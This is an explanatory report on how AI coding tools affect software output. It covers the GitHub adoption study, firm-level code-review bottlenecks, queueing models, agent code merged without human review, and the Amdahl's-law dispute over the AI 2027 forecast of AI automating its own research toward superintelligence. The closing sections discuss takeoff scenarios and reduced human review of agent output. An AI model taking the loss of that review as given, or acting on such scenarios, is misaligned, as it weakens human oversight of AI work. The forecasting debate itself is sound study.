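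About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But Lean code attached to a paper need not prove the paper's main result. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the code does not even state the main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always proves the main theorem, but a reader who assumed so would be wrong about one time in eight.

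Xena therefore recommends a set of tests for AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection. Several experienced Lean users want even more caution. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof and support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale, but they object to calls to do it as fast as possible because they think a careless version would probably do lasting damage.

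## More code, fewer releases: 100,000 developers on GitHub

After the person who asked for a piece of code has checked it, colleagues review it, someone merges it into the project, and someone decides when the project is ready for users. In the May 2026 paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Mert Demirer (who also worked on the model of AI chains), Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed the gains from AI through these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Developers who took up AI tools produced many times more code but shipped only about 30 percent more software.

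### Who adopted which tool

The paper divides software production into six stages. Developers write lines of code in files and bundle related changes into a commit, a saved step they can reverse. They submit commits for review in a pull request. Accepted changes become part of a project, and the project's owners periodically publish a numbered version, called a release.

The tools come in three generations. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched as Copilot in June 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which spread from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, which arrived in May 2025, work on a task in the cloud and submit a pull request, which a person still has to review and merge.

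Companies rarely publish who uses their tools, so the study combined Microsoft's internal records with traces in public code. For autocomplete, it used the start dates of Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when a subscription included no other AI tool. Microsoft's logs showed when each subscriber first used Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code reads a settings file with a distinctive name, so a developer's first change to such a file counted as adoption. Copilot's autonomous agent and OpenAI's Codex leave recognizable marks on the pull requests they open.

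The researchers then paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools. From developers who had been active one year earlier, on the same date or in the same week, they chose the one with the closest number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks. Going back a year avoids comparing AI users with people who quietly use AI. The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption, then subtracted the match's figure from the adopter's. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

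This method gives every developer the same weight. If one goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits.

The design assumes that without the tool an adopter's output would have changed as their match's did a year earlier. The two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the assumption. But people may take up a new tool just as they are about to get busy, so the study repeated the comparison with two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a lasting 14 percent rise in commits, though the margin of error included zero. Developers who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, still made 23 percent more commits than their matches after five months. Docker may itself increase output, so the study treats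 its effect as an upper limit on the bias.

### The gain at each stage

The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, in percent. The last column adds up the other three.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Files | 50.8 | 187.0 | 52.4 | 290.2 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
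| Pull requests opened | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | none computed | 30.5 |

The paper's headline figures for commits, 40, 140 and 180 percent, are rounded running totals of the third row. Its 50 percent figure for projects is based on the number of different projects a developer worked on in a week, finished or not. The autonomous agents' figures jump at pull requests because these agents open pull requests themselves.

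Nobody in the data went from no AI to all three tools. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted in 2025, many of whom probably had autocomplete already. If the agents' gains came on top of autocomplete's, the two would multiply, for total increases of about 230 percent in commits and 33 percent in releases.

The 30 percent increase in releases also covers fewer tools than the 180 percent increase in commits. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management, says the researchers calculated no release effect for autonomous agents because these agents cannot release software. The paper confirms this. Its 30 percent is 10.2 for autocomplete plus 20.3 for interactive agents, and commits rose by 145 percent for those same two generations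 of tools. A release belongs to a whole project, so the researchers could not separate the agent's part in it from the person's. The omission probably matters little, because about three quarters of the developers behind the 20.3 had adopted an autonomous agent, so that number likely already includes whatever its code added to their releases.

The 20.3 percent increase in releases is an average over groups with very different results. Releases rose by 29 percent among adopters of Claude Code and by 38 percent among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent. They hardly changed among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent or of Codex, although the Codex group made 94 percent more commits. The sample is also much smaller for releases than for commits, about 17,700 adoptions against 135,000, because a percentage change can be computed only for people who had a release in the weeks before adoption.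 The estimate therefore leaves out anyone who shipped a first release thanks to AI.

The steep drop in gains between code and releases comes mostly from people who had produced little before. Developers were sorted into tenths by their earlier output, separately for each stage. Interactive agents raised the number of lines changed about 130-fold in the lowest tenth and not at all in the highest. In the second-highest tenth, the drop was much smaller: lines rose by 14 percent, commits by 25, pull requests by 26 and releases by 10. The tenth with the most earlier releases had no increase in releases. Since the busiest quarter of adopters made roughly three quarters of all commits, total output must have grown by less than these averages suggest.

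Releases are a loose measure of output. The weekly figure is the number of a developer's recent projects that published at least one release. A project that publishes every month may keep doing so when its developers write three times as much code, with more in each release. Lines of code overstate the increase in output, because agents write wordier code than people do. Commits are less likely to overstate it, since the number of lines per commit did not fall.

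The human share depends heavily on the measure used. If developers worked the same hours as before and releases stayed the same size, 1.3 times as many releases would mean that each one still took 77 percent of the old hours. The same calculation with commits would give 36 percent. The paper has no data on hours, so neither figure could be calculated directly.

### How the authors get an elasticity of 0.25

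Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort that people add. If AI multiplies the output of one stage and human effort at the next stays the same, the gain passes on as follows:

gain = [θ × (gain at the stage before)^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between incoming work and human effort, and θ (theta) measures how strongly a stage's output responds to more incoming work. The loss is concentrated at the first step when σ is low and spreads over all the steps when σ is high, so the shape of the decline indicates which value of σ fits best.

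They fitted the two numbers to the autocomplete gains alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents also help at later stages. They started from the measured gain in lines, applied the formula five times and chose the values that brought the results closest to the five other measured gains. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The table compares the fitted gains with the measured ones and with the Docker group, in percent.

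| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 228 (starting value) | 183 |
| Files | 51 | 54 | 68 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 23 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 12 |

The formula fits quite well, but the Docker column weakens the conclusion. Docker's gains also shrink from very large to small, and they exceed autocomplete's for files, pull requests and releases. The paper describes the effects of the non-AI tools as much smaller than those of AI tools at every stage. This is broadly true of agents, but not of autocomplete, the only tool used to get the 0.25. Some people who took up Docker in 2025 may also have used AI, which would inflate the column. Even so, a similar decline in gains can appear when a developer is just entering a busy period.

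With the fitted values, writing code faster can add almost nothing more to releases. Unlimited code would raise releases by 9.4 percent, compared with the 9.1 percent that the formula assigns to the autocomplete of 2022. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, which is more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. The paper concludes that agents also speed up the later stages, and it predicts that the gap between code and shipped software will narrow as tools take over more of those stages.

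If AI never speeds up half of the work, an elasticity of 0.25 limits the overall speedup to about 2.5 times when people can move their freed time to the other half, and to 1.26 times when they can't. The paper's model assumes that they can't. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since someone who spends less time typing can review more. If they did shift their hours this way, the model attributes some of the gain from extra reviewing to substitution, and the true elasticity may be lower than 0.25. The paper calls the exercise suggestive and gives no margin of error for the estimate.

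### New apps and their users

GitHub as a whole shows the same pattern as the individual developers. Since early 2025, the number of merged pull requests has risen well above its earlier trend, and the number of new projects has also risen, but by less. To see whether the extra software reaches anyone, the study tracked new products in four marketplaces up to May 2026.

The number of new iPhone apps was 30,000 to 50,000 a month until early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps had declined for years, then recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

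More new apps came out, but their total use did not grow. Use was measured by the total ratings (for iPhone) or downloads (for Android and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The iPhone and Android totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the Chrome total kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

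Later App Store figures fit this pattern. Mendes (2026) reports that the number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by 2 percent (*App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower, the analytics firm that produced those numbers, has no access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects. Apple's finance chief described the App Store's performance from July to September 2026 as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). But Apple also cited a weak market for mobile games and changes to its business model in some countries, so the flat result is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

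Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought neither new hits nor niche products that suit their users better. Their evidence is good on hits but weaker on niche products. The share of iPhone apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but the number of such apps still grows if total releases rise by more than half. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that new apps in the first quarter of 2026 were up 84 percent on a year earlier. Some people may therefore have found an app that fits them better without the total number of ratings changing.

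Flat use has two possible causes, which the paper cannot separate. The new apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish apps that were not worth writing by hand. In that case, the human work of testing and polishing still limits output. Or the apps may be good enough but people have no more attention to give, in which case speeding up every stage of production would not raise use.

The app-store data also cover different people from the GitHub data. TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge in AI-built apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Every developer in the GitHub sample had made commits before adopting a tool, and the study excluded services such as Replit that cater to non-programmers. Unused apps from beginners are therefore not evidence that experienced developers' extra releases go unused.

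### Delays, selection and private code

Quartz noted in an article on the study that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and releases did build up gradually after adoption. But a fixed delay would only postpone the gain. Adopters of interactive agents had already doubled their commits in the first ten weeks, so the delay would have to be around five months or more to hide most of the effect on releases in weeks 21 to 30.

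More plausibly, teams need time to reorganize how they review and publish, and the tools kept changing in the meantime. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits declined and leveled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The figures for weeks 21 to 30 include only people who adopted agents by early September 2025, so the estimates describe agents that much stronger ones have since replaced.

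Selection can account for part of the individual numbers, but it doesn't explain why agents' gains shrink between commits and releases. If Docker's figures were entirely selection bias, subtracting them would leave interactive agents with 86 percent more commits and 8 percent more releases, a steeper drop than before. The same subtraction would leave autocomplete with no gain in releases. Autocomplete's effect on commits is better supported, because earlier field experiments found a productivity gain of about 26 percent, not far from the 36 percent here. Claude Code raised commits by 199 percent and Copilot's interactive agent by 43 percent, but the data can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the people who chose them.

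The human bottleneck remains an inference from these counts, because the study did not measure how long anyone spent reviewing or preparing a release. Supporting evidence comes from a study by Song and colleagues, cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on customers who write their own software. In that study, open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. Software that people build only for themselves, like software that companies keep in-house, would not appear in an app store.

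Much of the work with agents also happens outside public projects. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that the study's method could detect only 24 percent of the people who used an autonomous agent. The rest used agents only on private code.

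## Code review at 655 software firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of review times and private code, which the GitHub study lacked, from several hundred companies. They found that after a firm adopts AI agents, its engineers submit much more code, but their colleagues take over 50 percent longer to approve each change, and the firm finishes only slightly more work.

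### How the study compared firms

The two Harvard economists got their data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data combine personnel records, calendars, code activity from sites such as GitHub, logs from three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and records from Jira. Teams use Jira to list their work as "issues" and close each one when it is finished. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the firm's product, so resolved issues are closer to real output than commits or pull requests.

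The August 2026 version of the paper covered about 300 million events, such as commits and meetings, at 718 firms up to March 2026. A November revision extended the period to August 2026 and covered 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the revised results for a newsletter on software design. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample.

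Firms adopted the tools at different times, so those that had them could be compared with those that didn't yet. Suppose one firm gets agents in March and another in October. Between February and June, monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 at the first firm and from 100 to 105 at the second. The first firm would probably have had a similar increase of 5 without agents, so their estimated effect is 25 pull requests a month. From October on, the second firm has agents too, so the comparison has to use firms that adopt later or never. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

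The design assumes that without the tools, early adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton defend this by arguing that before companies buy software, they gather information, get approval from security staff and lawyers, and run small pilots, and that how long this takes varies a lot for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. But a firm with a big launch coming may hurry the approvals, and the estimate would then include extra work that the launch caused.

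The study also measures the effect on whole firms, including engineers who never open the tool. This makes the effects smaller than in studies of individual adopters, but it is the right way to measure whether a company gets more done. In an earlier post on Jellyfish's website, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor.

### More code, slightly more finished work

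The table shows the estimated change after adoption, in percent. Assistants are the earlier tools, which suggest code.

| Measure | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12 | 30 | 44 |
| Pull requests | 5 | 23 | 35.7 |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | no significant change | 13.7 |

The assistants' effects on lines and pull requests were too small to distinguish from zero. The 13.7 percent rise in resolved issues is borderline, according to Woodruff. The August version's estimates had ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. The later data cover five more months, possibly with better agents, and a different set of firms. Either change could have moved the estimate.

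Pull requests rose 35.7 percent and resolved issues rose 13.7 percent, so each issue took about 19 percent more pull requests than before. Demirer and colleagues found a similar loss between commits and releases. In the August version, Chen and Stratton tested whether the extra pull requests reflected bigger issues by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve an issue. The average predicted time did not change after adoption. They also counted completed epics, which are whole projects or features, and found no significant increase.

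The delays appeared in review. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. These estimates probably come from slightly different samples or averages, since two parts of a period can't both grow faster than the whole. Reviewers wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change, and in the August version they sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

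Firms responded by shifting people's time from coding to review. Woodruff reports estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7 percent and review labor rose by 43.4 percent. If reviewers had worked 58.5 percent longer on each pull request and handled 35.7 percent more of them, review labor would have more than doubled. Most of the added review time is therefore probably time between rounds, when a change is back with its author or waiting for a second look.

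These estimates also give a rough idea of the human share. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers in August, though their estimate was noisy and ruled out only a decline of more than 13.8 percent. If total hours stayed the same and engineers did only coding and review, both labor estimates can hold only if review took about a third of engineers' hours before agents and about half afterward. With 13.7 percent more issues resolved, each issue takes 88 percent of the old hours, about 45 percent for coding and 43 percent for review. If AI took over the rest of the coding and review stayed as it is now, the ceiling on speedup would be one divided by 0.43, or 2.3. An estimate based only on the old workflow, where review took about a third of the time, would have put the ceiling at 2.9.

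Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimated change was a slight decrease. This is consistent with Woodruff's interpretation that reviewers catch the additional mistakes agents make. But a count of bug reports doesn't measure how serious the bugs were, and the study has no data on outages. Woodruff also suspects that companies willing to pay for an analytics service are more disciplined than most.

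### Waiting, which Amdahl's law leaves out

Amdahl's formula adds up the time that people or machines spend working on a task. It has no term for the time a finished change waits for a reviewer. Nobody is working on the change during that wait, but it can easily last longer than the review.

Take a single reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day, so that each one takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour day on average. Changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. Let λ (lambda) be the number arriving per day, μ (mu) the number the reviewer can handle, and W the average stay in days, from submission to approval. A new change finds λW others ahead of it on average, because that is how many arrive during one average stay. In the standard model of a queue, each of those takes 1/μ of a day to clear, and the new change then needs 1/μ for its own review. So:

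W = (λW + 1)/μ

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 7 changes a day, the average stay is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a day. The reviewer works on the change for 48 minutes, and it waits for almost two hours. If an agent raises arrivals by 36 percent, to 9.5 a day, the average stay becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or 2 days, which is six times as long. The added time is all waiting. The review still takes 48 minutes, so the human hours per change and the speedup ceiling that follows from them stay the same. Above 10 changes a day, the queue keeps growing, so there is no average stay.

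The stay rises so steeply because the gap between 10 and the number of arrivals shrinks from 3 to 0.5. The firms in the study had a similar rise in pull requests, but their approval times rose by only 56 percent. One likely reason is that reviewers had spare capacity. If the reviewer in the example had received 5 changes a day instead of 7, a 36 percent rise would have brought 6.8 a day, and the stay would have increased by about 56 percent, from 0.2 days to 0.31, without anyone changing jobs.

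Firms also moved labor into review. If the number of changes a reviewer receives rises from 7 a day to 9.5, only a little help would prevent most of the delay. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 changes a day to 11.4 would limit the time a change spends in review to about half a day, 58 percent longer than when 7 arrived each day.

Review labor rose 43.4 percent, more than the number of pull requests, yet the wait got longer. If all the extra labor had been new capacity and each review had taken as long as before, the wait should have gotten shorter. Some of the extra labor must therefore have gone into harder reviews or come from time that reviewers already had available.

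A queue by itself does not explain why the firms resolved so few additional issues. As long as the reviewer can keep up, every submitted change eventually gets through, so the reviewer in the example approves 9.5 changes a day however long each one waits. Waiting reduces output when an author can't continue without the approved change, or has to redo it because colleagues have changed the surrounding code. Revisions reduce output more directly, because engineers spend time on the same issue twice. The rise in pull requests per issue and in the share of changes sent back for revision suggests that rework accounts for a good part of the loss. Chen and Stratton call the whole pattern a review bottleneck. Their model includes both waiting and rework, since in it AI affects the quality of the code as well as the speed of writing it.

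### The simulation to 2031

The November revision uses this model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031, an average of about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4 percent, an average of about 35 percent a year.

The plateau is another form of the ceiling in Amdahl's law. With the same number of engineers, 57.8 percent more output means that each unit still takes 63 percent of the old hours, however fast coding gets. This ceiling is lower than the 2.3 estimated above. The model may restrict how far coders can become reviewers, or changes may need more review as agents write more of them. The rough calculation behind the 2.3 could also be off.

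Output can level off only if, until 2031, every change still needs a reviewer, reviewers do not get faster, firms cannot keep adding reviewers, and AI-written code does not become much easier to check. The last condition is the most doubtful. In Wang's work on AdaBoost, newer models shortened the checking by producing a simpler proof, and agents that write clearer code and better tests could do the same for reviewers. The tools have also changed so quickly that the estimated rise in pull requests went from 23 to 35.7 percent between two versions of the same paper.

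The 57.8 percent and 341.4 percent figures are best read together as the model's estimate of the effect of faster review, which is nearly three times as much output by 2031. Neither is a forecast. The higher figure assumes that review speeds up as fast as coding, but the study found that reviews were getting slower.

Woodruff worries about how managers will use that estimate. A firm can shorten approval times with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help reviewers understand changes quickly. It can also approve more changes automatically, or set a target for approval time that people meet by reading less. Both approaches look the same on a dashboard, and the firm may not know for months which one shortened its approval times.

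### Letting AI do the reviewing

If reviewers hold up the work, firms could have AI review code too, and 79.1 percent of firms in the study had adopted AI review tools. But people still wrote most of the reviews and comments, so approval times rose. The tools may have been too new to make a difference, or firms may require a person's approval regardless of what the AI finds.

In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with the code. These reviewers may remember why an odd-looking line is there or which customer depends on it, and often nobody has written that down. An AI reviewer can read the whole code base in minutes but can't find information that exists only in a colleague's memory. Firms could narrow this gap by writing more of it down.

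The need for familiarity also makes queues longer. Suppose two reviewers each get 9.5 changes a day from their own part of the code, and each can review 10. A change takes an average of 2 days from submission to the end of review. If either reviewer could handle any change, the two would share one queue and the average would fall to about 1 day, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. New hires can't help until they have learned the code. In the longer term, fewer people may be qualified to review code if agents write it, because engineers have mostly come to know code by writing it.

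Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had gotten past the company's existing checks, including human reviewers, so the estimate is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to the human ones. It doesn't measure how many of the bugs caught by people would also be caught by an AI, which a firm would need to know before replacing its reviewers.

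Jellyfish turned on Cursor's Bugbot, an AI reviewer, for 18 of its own engineers. It reported that the number of pull requests they made more than doubled, although they neither worked longer nor wrote more code, so the average pull request must have shrunk by more than half. Small changes are easier to review, and this may have been a real improvement, but a count of pull requests can't show that the engineers finished more work. Jellyfish, which sells the software that counts the pull requests, makes the same point.

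An AI reviewer can remove most of the waiting by saving a little review time, even if it doesn't replace people. Suppose an AI finds the simple mistakes first and cuts the reviewer's time per change from 48 minutes to 38. The reviewer can now handle 12.5 changes a day instead of 10. If 9.5 changes arrive each day, the average stay falls from 2 days to a third of a day, the same as before the agent was introduced. Human hours per change fall by only a fifth, so the ceiling on output per human hour rises by at most a quarter. For a firm that mainly wants its changes out sooner, an AI that assists a busy reviewer may do nearly as much as one that replaces the reviewer.

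### Merging without a reviewer

Some projects have already dropped the human reviewer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a set of statistics on AI coding tools, covers 230 agent-written pull requests that GitHub projects merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026. Each project belonged to an organization or had been starred (bookmarked) by at least 10 users. No human reviewer was on record for 44.3 percent of the pull requests.

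People reviewed 87.5 percent of the changes from Cursor and 78.3 percent of those from GitHub Copilot, but only 38.7 percent from OpenAI's Codex and 33.3 percent from Claude Code. The median time to merge was 4.3 hours for Cursor and 11 minutes for Codex. The 230 pull requests came from at least six agents, so each percentage is based on a small number of cases. The agents may also have done different kinds of work.

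The 44.3 percent is also an upper limit on how much code was merged unread, because GitHub records a reviewer only if somebody submits a review. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads it and merges it leaves no such record, and this is the normal way to work in a project with a single maintainer. The figure therefore includes both checked work and autonomous work that nobody looked at.

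Reviews in open-source projects may be getting laxer whether or not the projects use AI agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects began using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. Agents did seem to make pull request descriptions 76.8 percent longer and testing modestly better.

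This looks like the opposite of what happened at the Jellyfish firms, where reviews became slower and drew more comments. The difference may be partly because companies answer to customers and managers, while a volunteer maintainer can simply accept a change. The comparison groups also matter, because Chen and Stratton measure adopters against firms that had not adopted yet. If reviews were getting faster everywhere, their 56.1 percent would partly reflect a speedup that adopters missed. Days before reading the study, Woodruff had claimed that most teams end up approving AI code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim because of these results.

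Agents' code needs more repair after merging than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same open-source projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6 percent of the fixes to agents' changes, so people did not have to do most of the repair by hand. But someone or something had to notice each problem first, and Barnett's counts exclude problems nobody has noticed yet.

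How much a firm would lose by dropping review depends on how many serious bugs its reviewers stop. Kwa's model of a single task, which weighs the time spent checking against the expected harm from bugs, also applies here. If a review takes 48 minutes and a serious bug wastes 40 hours, review saves time overall when it stops such a bug in more than one change in 50. If the reviewer stops one in 6 of every 100 changes, each review saves 144 minutes on average, three times as long as it takes. If an AI reviewer caught a third of those bugs first, the person's review would still save 96 minutes. It would stop being worthwhile once the AI caught more than two thirds of them, or earlier if the delay itself did much harm.

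These rates are invented, and neither the Jellyfish data nor the GitHub studies include the real ones. Firms could measure them by recording which serious bugs reviewers find in a sample of changes that an AI has already passed. If review takes about half of engineers' hours, as estimated above, removing it would at most double the number of issues they resolve, before counting the time they would spend on bugs that got through.

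One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company. The company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code, which adds to the human share of every change an agent makes.

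## The dispute over Amdahl's law in the AI 2027 forecast

At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, engineers still spent about 88 percent as many hours on each finished piece of work as before. Some forecasters expect AI research to need almost no human labor within a few years. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

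### Four milestones and their multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimate how fast AI would improve once it has mastered coding. They define four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, using 5 percent of its computing power. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not choosing them.
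- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median researcher, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

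Each milestone has a research multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. The multiplier covers only gains from better algorithms, not from larger training runs.

If people and AI share the work, the human share cannot exceed one divided by the multiplier. The table applies this limit to the median forecasts.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Largest human share | Human time left from a 40-hour week | Years to the next milestone, people alone | Years with AI |
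|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20 percent | 8 hours | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4 percent | 96 minutes | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4 percent | 10 minutes | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05 percent | 72 seconds | – | – |

At these multipliers, more than a century of human research would take about a year. The shares in the table are upper limits because they are calculated as if the AI's part took no time. If an AI worked 30 times faster than people and extra copies didn't help, a 25-fold speedup would leave people only 0.7 percent of the original hours for their part.

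Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning about the superhuman coder is much like Amdahl's. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people would still wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of just under 2. They get a higher number by assuming that faster coding would change how people do research. A lab could give all its computing power to its most promising project for a while (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess.

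The 25-fold speedup for the superhuman researcher rests on small surveys. AI 2027 estimates that if everyone at the lab worked 30 times faster, research would go only 7 times faster, because the computing power for experiments would not grow. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3, making everyone as good as the best adds a factor of 2.5, and the lack of diversity removes about half, which leaves 26. A survey of five current and former lab employees, with adjustments, gives 24. Multiplying separate gains, the method used for the coder, gave 417, which AI 2027 rejects as too high. The increase from 25 to 250 comes from a survey of eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company of its best researchers would progress 3.25 times faster than one of its median researchers, counting only the researchers' judgment about experiments. Two such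 steps multiply to a factor of about ten.

### Why old time shares can mislead

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the objection from Amdahl's law that any activity AI can't speed up, such as gathering data, would cap the pace of research. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster, much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress.

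This is correct but incomplete. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half implementing them. An AI then instantly chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, while people implement them at the old speed. The same progress now takes a tenth as many experiments, so implementation takes 5 percent of the original total time, and research goes 20 times faster. The original time split would have suggested a maximum speedup of 2. Amdahl's law still holds if the human share is measured per unit of progress, since one divided by 0.05 is 20. But nobody can work out that share from how researchers spend their time today.

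### Newman's bet

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote the best-known reply, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), for the forum LessWrong. He called the forecast the best-researched case for short timelines, but thought it relied on too many guesses, each dependent on the one before.

He begins by noting that, besides designing, running and analyzing experiments, people at AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. The list will probably grow, since teaching a model law or business planning may require its own data and experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. For example, if nobody finds a good way to judge answers to subjective questions, a lab can't quickly improve its models on such questions, even if everything else in the lab is automated.

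A speedup of 1,000 times or more requires AI to accelerate practically every detail of the process. Newman noted that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and he called a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection". He thought the imaginary AI that chooses experiments was a poor answer because it treats progress as the product of two factors. When there are many activities, better choices can make up for some slow ones but not all. He also expected AI to develop good judgment about experiments well after it could implement them, too late to produce the early multipliers.

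In the comments he illustrated this with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each taking at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and little or no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

The example rules out speedups of 250 and 2,000 but allows 25. If the 200 activities all took equal time, however, the last ten would take 5 percent of the total and the limit would be 20, which would rule out 25 as well. The result depends heavily on how much time is spent on the activities that are hard to speed up, and neither side had measured that.

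It also depends on whether a lab can change the mix of its work. Eli Lifland replied that the supplement had answered a simpler objection, which ignored shifts in what researchers do, and accepted that Newman's was more sophisticated. If AI never speeds up 1 percent of the work, the maximum speedup is 100-fold with fixed proportions, about 460-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and 10,000-fold at 0.5. A 250-fold speedup is therefore conceivable, but only if the lab can partly replace that 1 percent with more of the other work.

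### Greenblatt's reply: the milestones leave nothing over

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed a different step. He asked readers to imagine the thousand best mathematicians, each copied a billion times and running a thousand times faster. He expected mathematics to progress more than a thousand times faster, even though it also consists of many different activities, because the copies could do everything the mathematicians could do. Newman's argument would seem to apply to this case too, so it had to be missing something.

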